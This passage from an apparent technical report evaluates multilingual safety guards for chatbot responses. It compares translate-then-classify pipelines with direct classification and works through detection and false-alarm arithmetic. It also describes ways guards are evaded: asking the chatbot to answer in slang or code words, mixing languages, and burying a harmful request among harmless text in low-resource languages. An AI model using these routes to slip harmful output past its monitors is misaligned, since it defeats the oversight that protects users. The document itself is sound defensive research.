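An operator can use the same round trip as a test by translating English responses with known labels into Hausa and back, then counting how many change label. The count includes errors from both directions, so it may overstate the loss in a live pipeline. But, as with X-Guard's test texts, machine-translated Hausa is probably easier to translate back, which lowers the count.

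For *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate English safety examples into Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The model also wrote two freer versions of each example, a "local" one with slang or place names from the target culture and a "challenging" one meant to sound native and be hard to translate into English. One native speaker per language rated 100 sentences, giving a 2 if both the label and the meaning were preserved, a 1 if only the label was, and a 0 if the label had changed.

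The published averages do not show how many sentences scored 0, but they limit how many could have. Chinese translations averaged 1.75 out of 2, so the 100 sentences lost 25 points in total. A sentence loses two points when its label changes, so at most 12 labels can have changed. The number could also be zero, if every lost point came from a sentence whose meaning changed but whose label did not. The table gives each average and the limit calculated this way.

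| Version | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 (at most 1%) | 1.75 (at most 12%) | 1.90 (at most 5%) |
| Local | 1.67 (at most 16%) | 1.73 (at most 13%) | 1.91 (at most 4%) |
| Challenging | 1.32 (at most 34%) | 1.58 (at most 21%) | 1.75 (at most 12%) |

Plain translations kept most labels, but scores fell as the wording became more local. Some of the loss in the freer versions comes from GPT-4o mini's rewriting rather than from translation. The raters also saw the English label before judging, which probably made them more inclined to say it still applied. Even so, a screen most needs native speakers for texts full of local references, and such texts are scarce in machine-translated benchmarks.

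Native speakers rated 945 translations in MultiJail and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Together they make up 11% of the translations, though many of these problems would not change the harm label.

All these counts start from English text, and the evidence on translation into English is less direct. Kobellarz and Silva found lower toxicity scores for translated Portuguese comments, but these do not necessarily mean that translation removed harm, because a classifier can score two languages differently even when the translation is good. X-Guard's low scores in poorly translated languages also reflect language-identification errors. Neither result measures the share of harmful Hausa responses that would still be harmful after translation into English.

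### The effect on the whole pipeline

That share is the most important unknown in estimating how much a pipeline will catch. Let p be the share of harmful responses that the translator renders faithfully enough to preserve the harm. Let D be the guard's detection rate on those, and q its detection rate on the damaged ones. Then

detection rate = p × D + (1 − p) × q

The value of q is usually above zero, because a damaged translation may still contain something suspicious. All the numbers that follow are assumptions, not measurements. With p = 0.80, D = 0.95 and q = 0.30,

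detection rate = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82

Harmless responses need a similar sum. Assume that the guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses whose translation is sound. Assume also that 3% of harmless responses gain something harmful-looking in translation, and that the guard flags 60% of those. Then

false-alarm rate = 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.0194 + 0.0180 = 0.0374

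The false-alarm rate almost doubles, from 2% to about 3.7%. The next table applies both results to a million responses, 100 of them harmful.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, translated faithfully | 80 | 76 |
| Harmful, damaged in translation | 20 | 6 |
| Harmless, translated soundly | 969,903 | 19,398 |
| Harmless, with harm added in translation | 29,997 | 17,998 |

The screen catches 82 of 100 harmful responses but also withholds about 37,400 harmless ones, so about one flag in 457 is correct. With a perfect translator, the same guard would catch 95 harmful responses and flag about 20,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 212 would be correct.

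Of the 18 missed responses, four were translated faithfully and the other 14 lost their harm in translation. A guard that caught every faithfully translated case would raise the detection rate only to 86%. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 with the original guard would raise it to 88.5%, so under these assumptions a better translator improves detection more than a better English guard.

The formula also shows when translation is worthwhile. If a guard that reads Hausa directly catches a share d of harmful responses at the same false-alarm rate, translating first catches more only if

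p > (d − q) / (D − q)

With d = 0.75 and the other values as before, p has to exceed 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69.

The 3% is the least certain input to the estimate of added harm, because the chance of a translation error grows with the length of the answer. If a translator independently adds something toxic to 0.2% of sentences, 3.9% of 20-sentence responses will contain at least one such addition (1 − 0.998²⁰). But one rude word in 20 ordinary sentences may not be enough for the guard to flag the response, so 60% may be too high.

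The average value of p can also mislead because it describes ordinary traffic. A user who wants to evade the screen can ask the chatbot to answer in slang or agreed code words until the translator loses the meaning. For that user, p is close to zero and the detection rate drops to about 30%. An operator therefore needs a separate estimate for deliberate evasion.

### Countermeasures and what they miss

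The operator can distrust any translation that a quality-estimation model scores badly. Zhang and colleagues compared such scores with native speakers' ratings of 315 requests per language. The rank correlation for COMETKiwi was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.27 in Thai and 0.10 in Chinese. The best of their four automatic measures, XCOMET-XL, reached 0.36, 0.28 and 0.18. Filtering by scores so weakly correlated with people's ratings would miss many bad translations. The scores also cannot reveal harm that depends on local knowledge when the translation is correct. Costa-jussà and colleagues found almost no correlation across languages (−0.06) between average translation quality and how much toxicity a translator adds.

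Switching from the English guard to a multilingual one when a translation is doubtful may gain little. In the same example, suppose a quality cut-off flags half of the damaged translations and a tenth of the sound ones. About 112,000 responses per million then go to a multilingual guard that classifies the original text. These include ten harmful responses with damaged translations and eight with faithful ones. If the multilingual guard catches 60% of harmful responses, it finds six of the ten, where the English guard would have found three. But it finds only about five of the eight, where the English guard would have found between seven and eight, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. It is better to use both guards and withhold a response if either flags it, though this causes more false alarms.

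The operator can translate each response with two systems and flag it if the guard classifies either version as harmful. If both systems have the error rates assumed above and make errors independently, both would damage only 4% of harmful responses, and the detection rate would rise to about 92% (0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.30). The false-alarm rate would also rise, to about 5.4%, because either translator can add harm. Per million responses, the screen would catch ten more harmful ones and withhold about 16,900 more harmless ones.

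Real translators will gain less because they tend to fail on the same expressions. The Chinese and Bengali versions of MultiJail lost the meaning of "roofie" in the same way. Two systems trained on similar web text will probably lack the same Hausa slang, and their agreement on a wrong translation will make it look reliable.

If the translator refuses, the pipeline should treat the refusal as a warning, not as a translation. For example, if the translator refuses 10% of harmful responses and detection on the rest stays at 82%, the overall detection rate falls to 74% when the guard passes the refusals as ordinary text. It rises to 84% when the pipeline flags them.

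Detecting a translator's refusals is harder for chatbot responses than for social-media posts. When the chatbot declines a request in Hausa, a correct English translation reads "I can't help with that", and a classifier such as Minos will mistake it for a refusal by the translator. This error matters little to the user when the screen only replaces one refusal with another, but it matters more when the chatbot declined one part of a question and answered the rest. The translator may also refuse to translate harmless answers about medicines or crime. At the rates in *MultiSlav*, that would add about 1,200 to 5,500 flags per million responses, or more if long answers give the translator more occasions to refuse. Dedicated translation systems avoid most of these problems, but they can still soften or drop harmful words without any sign.

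Native speakers can recognize coded expressions and local threats that software misses. At one minute per case, reviewing the 37,478 flags in the worked example would take them about 625 hours, so the operator has to select cases, such as those where two translations lead to different verdicts or where the guard's score is close to the threshold. A mistranslation that passes both the quality score and the guard by a wide margin will never reach a reviewer.

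Reading a random sample of unflagged responses would not find many of these either, because at 100 harmful responses per million, a sample of 10,000 contains about one. To estimate p, the operator needs native speakers to write or collect several hundred harmful responses in the language, including some in slang, and compare each with its English translation. With 200 such responses and a measured p of 0.80, the true value would probably lie between about 0.74 and 0.85.

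## Whether translating first classifies harm more accurately

An operator can compare translate-then-classify with direct classification, without estimating p, by running both on the same texts and checking the results against human labels. Researchers have done this for toxic posts in 17 languages, and translating first usually did better. But its advantage was smallest in the languages with the least text, where most scores were too low to support using either method. No published study seems to have checked both methods against human labels for chatbot responses in low-resource languages.

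### Early tests with one toxicity service

In *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, Roy, Suresh and colleagues used Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google and its Jigsaw unit, to score comments from Wikipedia discussion pages in five languages. They then translated the comments into English with Google's translation service and scored them again. The table shows how well Perspective's verdicts on the originals matched human labels, and how often those verdicts stayed the same after translation.

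| Language | Detection rate, original | Precision, original | Same verdict after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 54.5% | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| Spanish | 56.4% | 92.3% | 85.5% |
| French | 48.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Russian | 37.8% | 92.0% | 81.5% |
| Portuguese | 98.5% | 34.2% | 61.4% |

The last column measures agreement between Perspective's verdicts on the translations and its verdicts on the originals, not accuracy. In Portuguese, Perspective flagged nearly every toxic comment, but about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. After translation, it kept only about 40 of every 100 flags. Those 40 could include all of the roughly 34 toxic comments among the original 100, which would be a large improvement, or they could be mostly false alarms.

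Of the 3,296 Russian comments that Perspective had rated non-toxic, 636 received a toxic verdict after translation into English. Roy and colleagues say these comments became toxic through translation, but some were probably correct detections, since Perspective had missed 62% of the toxic Russian originals. The team recommended considering the verdicts on both the translation and the source text, an early form of the rule that flags a text if either version looks harmful.

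### Toxic posts in 17 languages

Bell and colleagues scored both methods against human labels in *Translate, then Detect*. They used ten datasets of posts and comments, all written and labelled by people, ranging from 500 test posts in Hebrew to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese. Some datasets are labelled for hate speech and others for abuse or toxicity, but the team treated all three labels as toxicity. They translated the text into English with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, NLLB and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight classifiers were small open models.

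The team distinguished two situations for direct classification. In the first, the classifier has been trained on data from the same collection as the test posts, so it has seen similar text labelled under the same rules. In the second, which is more common, the operator has only a classifier trained on other data. The table gives the highest AUC any pipeline reached in each situation, with languages ordered from fewest to most documents in FineWeb-2.

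| Language | Documents (millions) | Direct, matching training data | Direct, other training data | Translated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Thai | 35.9 | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
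| Ukrainian | 47.6 | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Translating first beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. In the other three, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, the two scores were equal to two decimals. Translation also beat classifiers with matching training data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish) and practically tied with them in French and Italian. An operator with no labelled data in a well-resourced language can therefore expect translation to do about as well as a classifier trained for the purpose, except perhaps in Russian.

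The Ukrainian gain, one of the two largest, may overstate the benefit of translation. One of the eight classifiers covers Ukrainian and was trained on TextDetox, the collection that supplied the Ukrainian test posts. But the results include no Ukrainian score for a classifier trained on data from the same collection, so they compare translation with a classifier that wasn't trained on such posts.

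### Less gain with less text

To see what determines the gain from translating, Bell and colleagues used the same two classifiers throughout. An English classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments scored the translations, and a multilingual classifier that covers 102 languages scored the originals. They subtracted the AUC on the originals from the AUC on the translations. With all four translators they plotted, this difference grew with the number of web documents in the language. It also grew with the estimated quality of the translations, though that plot covers only seven languages, all with at least 20 million documents.

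The best scores in the table show the same pattern. In the ten languages from Thai to Russian, translating first gave an average AUC about 0.1 higher than a classifier trained on other data. In the six from Kannada to Hindi, the average gain was under 0.03. A shortage of text weakens the translator as well as the direct classifier. Bell and colleagues warn that translating first could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages even if it helps most of them.

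But in all six languages from Kannada to Hindi, both methods scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless posts above toxic ones. Five of the six test sets come from a single collection of comments in Indian languages, and the sixth is the set of 500 Hebrew posts. The low scores may be due more to these collections than to the languages. For example, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained a classifier on 4,171 Hindi posts from a different collection, and it reached an F1 of 85%.

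Bell and colleagues do not explain the low scores. One possible cause is that the "toxic" and "harmless" labels were swapped in these test sets, in which case the table would list the worst pipeline for each language, not the best. Another is that what the classifiers score as toxic has little in common with what the annotators marked. In either case a worse translation could raise the score, since garbled text moves the AUC up towards 0.5. The choice of translator is some evidence of this. GPT-4o gave the best result in nine of the other eleven languages, but in these six the best translator was always a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

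Among the ten languages other than these six, translating first beat classifiers trained on other data in nine. That is better evidence for translating Thai or Ukrainian than the count of 13 in 16, but it is not evidence about Kannada or Telugu. The trend with language resources is also less certain than it looks, because the results for the lowest-resource languages come almost entirely from these doubtful test sets.

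The result for Amharic, the language with the least text, suggests the opposite. Translation by Llama 3.1 8B gave an AUC of 0.99, against 0.88 for a classifier with matching data. But no other language reached 0.99, not even Spanish or German, and a small model is unlikely to translate Amharic better than it translates those two. The hateful posts in the Amharic collection may also differ from the harmless ones in topic or style, and a rough translation may preserve that difference.

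### Choosing the best of many pipelines

The table also favours translation because it reports the best of up to 20 translating pipelines per language, from five translators and four classifiers that accept English. In Kannada, only one of the eight classifiers accepts the original text. The best of 20 pipelines will usually beat a single one, even if a typical translating pipeline is no better than classifying the original.

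An operator would also have to know which of the 20 to install. The best combination varied by language, and identifying it requires labelled posts, which the operator of a Kannada or Amharic service lacks. When Bell and colleagues used the 102-language classifier for both the originals and the translations, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages. This comparison is fairer, although they still picked the best translator for each language.

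### Language models as judges

Bell and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B to label each post "toxic" or "not toxic", once in the original language and once in its own English translation. Because the model returned only a label, they compared accuracy (the share of correct labels) instead of AUC. Llama was more accurate on translations than on originals in six of the seven low-resource languages. Translating and then using the conventional English classifier was also more accurate than using Llama in six of the seven. In better-resourced languages, the differences were small.

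The team concludes that a conventional classifier is the better choice for low-resource languages. But if the seven are the ones with the fewest documents, at least five of those six wins came in languages where the same pipeline's AUC was below 0.5. A classifier can have high accuracy without telling toxic and harmless posts apart. If 600 of 1,000 test posts are harmless, a classifier that never flags anything is right 60% of the time. A judge that catches 60% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones is right only 54% of the time, even though it flags toxic posts more often than harmless ones. The classifier's advantage in Kannada or Telugu may arise this way.

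Llama 3.1 8B is also a weak judge by current standards, and other general-purpose models beat most dedicated guards on AfriGuard. The comparison is therefore evidence against using a small general model to judge Kannada posts directly, but it doesn't show that every language model will do worse than an older English classifier.

### Newer classifiers for the original text

The eight classifiers detect toxic posts, and most of them predate the guard models that now screen chatbots. The comparison did not include PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard. OmniTOX, which covers 1,600 languages, appeared later, and Alastruey and colleagues name only two earlier toxicity detectors that cover at least 200. A modern guard that classifies the original text directly might reduce or eliminate translation's advantage, but a better English guard would also improve the translation pipeline.

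*HaloGuard 2.0* gives an idea of how much translating first could still improve accuracy. Its developers trained a version of their guard with 0.8 billion parameters to classify responses, using PolyGuard's training data. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), this version averaged an F1 of 83.1% on PolyGuard's response test, compared with the 74.1% that Kumar and colleagues reported for their own best model. Most languages scored within 4.4 points of English, but Thai scored 73.9% and Hindi 64.2%, although both are among the 17 training languages.

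In Hindi, the guard missed 22.2% of harmful responses, compared with 4.6% in English. It also wrongly flagged an estimated 13% of harmless Hindi responses. Its detection rate of 77.8% and F1 of 64.2% imply a precision of about 55%, and the 13% follows from that precision and the 16.6% share of test responses that are harmful.

The test contains the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so the English result is roughly what a perfect translation of the Hindi responses would achieve, just as the English AfriGuard scores set a rough ceiling for requests. Translating first could raise detection in Hindi by up to 17.6 points. The gain from a real translator depends on p, the share of harmful responses that stay harmful in English. By the break-even formula, with D = 0.954 for English, d = 0.778 for Hindi and the earlier assumption q = 0.30, translating first is more accurate if p exceeds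 0.73. The formula assumes equal false-alarm rates, but the guard probably flags fewer harmless responses in English than in Hindi, so the true threshold is somewhat lower. An up-to-date translator should exceed it for Hindi, at least on machine-translated test responses like these.

An operator who can pay for labels can instead train a classifier in the original language. Bokaei and colleagues trained a separate hate-speech classifier for each of 14 languages, most of them on fewer than 10,000 posts, and tested every classifier on every language. When the training and test languages were the same, F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless posts, ranged from 75% in Korean and Chinese to 96% in English. Training data from a related language sometimes worked as well. A classifier trained only on Urdu reached 85% on Hindi posts, the same score as the one trained on Hindi.

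Classifiers trained on English scored 78% in French, 74% in Spanish and 69% in German, 16 to 21 points below classifiers trained in those languages. Training on all 14 languages together lowered scores in several of the less-resourced ones, and Hindi fell by 12 points. Training on Hindi, Urdu and Bengali together raised Hindi to 90%, but the team had chosen this group after seeing which languages helped each other on the same test posts.

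These results come from social-media posts, and the team did not test a translation pipeline. But they suggest that a few thousand labelled texts in a language, or in a close relative, can make a direct classifier good enough that translation adds little. Bell and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since translation beat classifiers with matching data in only three of seven languages. Getting enough labelled text is harder for a language such as Hausa than for Hindi, because Hausa's relatives also have few labelled posts.

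### Comparisons on model responses

Toxic posts differ from harmful chatbot answers, and later research has done little to show whether findings about one apply to the other. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still relies on Bell and colleagues for its discussion of pipelines that translate first, and notes that translation errors affect the classification, especially for dialects and mixed-language text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* names translating first as a possible remedy for guards that block too much in other languages, but does not test it. Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 on responses, but only on machine-translated ones in well-resourced languages.

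*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) tested guards on models' answers to 50 harmful requests from MultiJail in each of four languages, apparently without translating the answers first. The Qwen guard agreed with human annotators on all of the Korean answers, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones and 70% of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemma guard agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. With 50 answers, the Qwen guard's true accuracy in Swahili could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The annotators read GPT-5's Korean translations instead of the Swahili answers, so a translation error could make a correct guard look wrong.

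The closest thing to a direct comparison is a check on the grading method in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). The AI agents in the study received a harmful request together with the address of a web page that would help with it. GPT-4o graded their answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. To test whether the grades were reliable in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, Nawal et al. used NLLB to translate 802 of the answers into English and had GPT-4o grade them again under the same instructions.

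The next table sorts the answers by which version GPT-4o labeled harmful. In the rows marked "instructed", the request was in English and the team told the model to answer in the other language. In the remaining rows, the request was in that language.

| Answers | Both versions | Original only | Translation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 62 | 14 | 31 | 56 |
| Igbo, instructed | 77 | 4 | 20 | 68 |
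| Swahili | 69 | 7 | 18 | 54 |
| Swahili, instructed | 76 | 9 | 8 | 78 |
| Lao | 34 | 3 | 10 | 28 |
| Haitian Creole | 36 | 1 | 3 | 36 |

GPT-4o gave the original answer and its English translation the same label in 72% (Igbo) to 95% (Haitian Creole) of cases. When the labels differed, the translation was usually the one labeled harmful. This shift is too large to be chance for both sets of Igbo answers and for the Swahili answers to Swahili requests. It is the opposite of what we would expect if translation mainly erased harm.

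Nobody knows whether the extra "harmful" labels are correct. GPT-4o may have missed harm in Igbo that became plain in English, or NLLB may have turned vague or confused answers into ones that seem to help with the request. Native speakers checked GPT-4o's grades only in English, Chinese and Hindi, and agreed with them 78% to 85% of the time. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, called fewer of the original answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four low-resource languages. If Gemini is right, GPT-4o was already too strict before translation, and more of the extra labels would be false alarms. Both comparisons, like the Perspective scores, measure agreement rather than accuracy.

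The choice of translator affected the harm labels about as much as translating at all. Nawal and colleagues retranslated 312 of the Igbo and Swahili answers with Microsoft's translation service and had them labelled again. In Igbo, GPT-4o gave the NLLB and Microsoft translations of an answer the same label 72.6% of the time, no more often than it did for the original and the Microsoft translation.

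Many of the disagreements concern borderline cases. A grade of 3 means that the answer engaged carelessly with the request but included nothing prohibited. When the team counted only grades of 4 and 5 as harmful, agreement between the labels for the Igbo and Swahili originals and their translations rose to at least 89.9%. Part of this rise is automatic, because a stricter rule counts fewer answers as harmful. But it suggests that operators who want to catch only clearly dangerous answers need worry less about which version the guard reads.

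### Flagging a response if either path flags it

Since each method catches texts that the other passes, an operator can run both and withhold a response if either one flags it. All the inputs in this example are assumptions. Suppose direct classification detects 60% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Translating first detects 82% and wrongly flags 3.7% (3.74% before rounding), as in the earlier worked example. If the two paths make their errors independently, a harmful response gets through only when both miss it:

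detection rate = 1 − 0.40 × 0.18 = 0.928

A harmless response reaches the user only when both pass it:

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.9626 = 0.086

Detection rises to about 93%, but the share of harmless responses withheld also rises, from 3.7% to 8.6%. At the other extreme, direct classification might catch only responses that the translating path also catches. Detection would then stay at 82%, and the second classifier would add only false alarms. The table applies these cases to a million responses, 100 of them harmful.

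| Rule | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classification only | 60 | 50,000 |
| Translating first only | 82 | 37,400 |
| Either path, independent errors | 93 | 85,500 |
| Either path, direct path catches nothing new | 82 | 50,000 to 87,400 |

The range in the last row depends on how much the two paths' false alarms overlap. The total is 50,000 if the direct path also wrongly flags every response that the translating path wrongly flags, and about 87,400 if it wrongly flags none of them. Even if the two paths' errors are independent, the operator withholds about 4,500 more harmless responses for each additional harmful one caught. That may be acceptable for instructions on making a weapon, but hardly for rude language.

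The rule also needs to outperform a simpler alternative. An operator who tolerates 8.6% false alarms could lower the translating path's threshold until it reached that rate, and would catch more than 82% of harmful responses without a second classifier. Raising both thresholds so that each path flags about 1.9% of harmless responses would keep the combined rate near 3.7%, but each path would then detect less than assumed here. Only a test at equal false-alarm rates can show whether two paths detect more harm than one.

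The multilingual guard and the English guard are unlikely to make independent errors. Both probably learned what counts as harm from similar English data, so both may miss the same subtle manipulation. The multilingual guard will probably also fail on slang or code words that the translator gets wrong.

False alarms probably overlap too. A harmless answer about drug doses or burglary looks suspicious in any language, so the real false-alarm rate may be lower than 8.6%. In the labels that Nawal and colleagues collected, GPT-4o flagged 38 of the 802 answers only in the original and 90 only in translation, so the overlap is not complete. But without human labels, it is unclear whether these flags were correct, and a separate direct guard might differ from the translating path more than GPT-4o's judgments of the two versions differ from each other.

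The operator can measure the useful part of the overlap directly. Let c be the share of the translating path's misses that direct classification catches. Then

detection rate = 0.82 + 0.18 × c

If the errors are independent, c is 0.60, and if they overlap completely, c is 0. At c = 0.30, the combined rule detects about 87% of harmful responses. To estimate c, the operator needs harmful responses labelled by speakers of the language, but only those the translating path misses are useful, about 36 in a set of 200. If direct classification caught 11 of those 36, the estimate of c would be about 0.30, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.47, which puts the combined rule's detection rate between 85% and 90%.

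## Responses that mix languages or scripts

A response that mixes languages is harder to classify for harm, whether or not it is translated first. A chatbot may produce such responses when it adopts a bilingual user's style. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao et al., 2026) describes mixing languages as the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging services.

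### Mixed text in ordinary use

Linguists call mixing languages code-switching, and some use "code-mixing" for switches within a sentence. A Hindi speaker might text a colleague "Kal meeting hai, please time pe aana", which means "There's a meeting tomorrow, please come on time." Three of the seven words are English, and the other four are romanised Hindi, written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script.

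Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) say in *Going PLACES* that people in many formerly colonised countries mix a local language with English or French in everyday communication. They asked students in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India to find failures in image generators, and let them write in any language they preferred. About 20% of the prompts switched language within a sentence. The students were trying to make the systems fail, so the prompts are not a sample of everyday writing, but the organisers had encouraged them to use their ordinary conversational language.

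Some people mix languages to get past a guard, but it doesn't always work. *BanglaShield* (2026), a paper about a guard for Bangla, cites a study of Indian languages in which harmful requests succeeded less often in romanised or mixed form when the model had to answer in a fixed data format. An operator who treated mixed text as a sign of attack would mostly penalize bilingual users.

### What goes wrong at each stage

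The pipeline described earlier gives each response a single language label. If a response with seven English sentences and three Hausa sentences is labelled English, all of it goes to the English guard with the Hausa untranslated. Romanised text is even harder to label, because a language identifier trained on Hindi in Devanagari may mistake romanised Hindi for English or a third language. Single words can also be ambiguous, since "the" can mean "were" in romanised Hindi.

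Mixed text also tends to lower the language identifier's confidence, so the pipeline sends more of it to the fallback guard, which has a stricter threshold. Bilingual users will then get more refusals even when the answers to their questions are no more dangerous than anyone else's.

Splitting a sentence wherever the language changes removes context that a translator needs. For example, Hindi uses "kal" for both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and only the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer means. If the sentence is left whole, dedicated translators often copy words they don't recognize into the translation unchanged. This is harmless for English words, but a dangerous word in romanized Hindi may reach the English guard in a form it can't interpret.

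Romanised spelling also varies from writer to writer. The Hindi word for "not", for example, can be written "nahi", "nahin" or "nai". The tokeniser, the software that cuts text into the pieces a model processes, may split each spelling differently. Gupta and colleagues point out that tokenisers also break words in non-Latin scripts into meaningless fragments.

Even a guard model that recognizes every word may miss harm spread over several spans. If the verb is in Hausa and its object is in English, neither part alone shows what the sentence advises.

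The last stage compares the score with a threshold. An operator who has set one threshold per language has none for mixed responses, but can set one using the earlier method for fixing the false-alarm rate. This needs only a sample of harmless mixed responses, which a service with many bilingual users already produces.

### Guards tested on mixed prompts

Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard and other guards on two sets of prompts. The first is the MultiJail requests, in English and in a machine-generated version that mixes languages. The second is Aegis 1.0, a safety dataset, in English, fully translated, and in mixed-language form. The table shows F1 for harmful prompts as a percentage.

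| Guard | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
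| MD Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |

Kumar and colleagues report a considerable drop on the mixed MultiJail requests for every guard except Llama Guard 3, although Google's service lost only about one point. Llama Guard 3 hardly changed, but its score was lower to begin with. The larger PolyGuard fell by more than five points and still scored almost nine points higher than Llama Guard 3.

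On Aegis, five of these six guards did better on mixed prompts than on fully translated ones. The mixed versions probably kept some English words, which the guards handle best. If so, the difficulty of a mixed text depends on how much of it is in English, and a mixture of Hausa and French could be much harder than one of Hausa and English.

The MultiJail scores are a poor measure of false alarms because nearly all the requests are harmful. If 45 of the 315 were harmless, as GPT-5.2's ratings suggested in the Stanford test, a guard that flagged every text would have an F1 of 92%, higher than either PolyGuard score on the mixed requests.

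Yang and colleagues tested MrGuard, their guard for prompts, on two kinds of mixed-language input. In the first, the MultiJail requests themselves mix languages. In the second, each unsafe request is in one language and is placed among harmless text in less-resourced languages. The table again gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over several languages for the unaltered requests and for both altered forms.

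| Guard | English | Mixed languages | Request on its own | Request among harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 92.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 51.9 | 0.6 |

Llama Guard 3 again lost little when languages were mixed, but it missed nearly all requests surrounded by harmless text. If every request in the set counts as harmful, its F1 scores correspond to a detection rate of about 63% for requests on their own and under 5% for the surrounded ones. A good result on one form of mixing doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

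MrGuard and GuardReasoner, which both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, held up best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which is plausible, but the guards also differ in their training data, and these tests did not separate the two effects. As with PolyGuard, the developers of the winning guard ran the test.

The X-Guard pipeline checks whether a text consists of separate passages in several languages and, if so, translates them one at a time. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested it on 100 prompts of this form, half of them safe, in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard officially supports none of the five languages, which partly explains the gap.

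The team also published F1 scores of 82.5% for X-Guard and 55.6% for Llama Guard. If these average the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, Llama Guard either caught 12 of the 50 unsafe prompts with no false alarms, or caught all 50 and wrongly flagged 38 safe ones. Yang and colleagues' results make the first far more likely. Under the same assumption, X-Guard either caught 33 with no false alarms, or caught all 50 with 17 false alarms. The difference matters to an operator because X-Guard would let through about a third of the harmful prompts in the first case and refuse about a third of the harmless ones in the second.

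The test covers only the kind of mixing that X-Guard's first module is designed to recognize. It includes no sentences like the one about the meeting, where the language changes every word or two.

### Verdicts that change in both directions

The prompts that Rastogi and colleagues collected are closer to how people write, because people wrote the mixed text themselves. In a small comparison, the team ran two filters, Google's ShieldGemma and Perspective, on the mixed prompts directly, then again after using Google Translate to turn the non-English words into English.

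| Verdicts on the same prompt | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe only in the mixed version | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma called only 5.46% of the English versions unsafe, and it passed about 39% of those when the same prompts mixed languages, which is 2.13% of all the prompts. Perspective passed about 25% of the prompts it had flagged in English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing languages can get harmful prompts past a filter.

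The change from unsafe to safe was nearly as large. Translation into English changed the verdict to safe for about 32% of the mixed prompts that ShieldGemma had called unsafe and about 24% of those that Perspective had. It raised the total share of unsafe verdicts by only 0.6 percentage points for ShieldGemma and 0.3 for Perspective. The filters were therefore only slightly more lenient on mixed text than on English, though their verdicts on mixed text were inconsistent.

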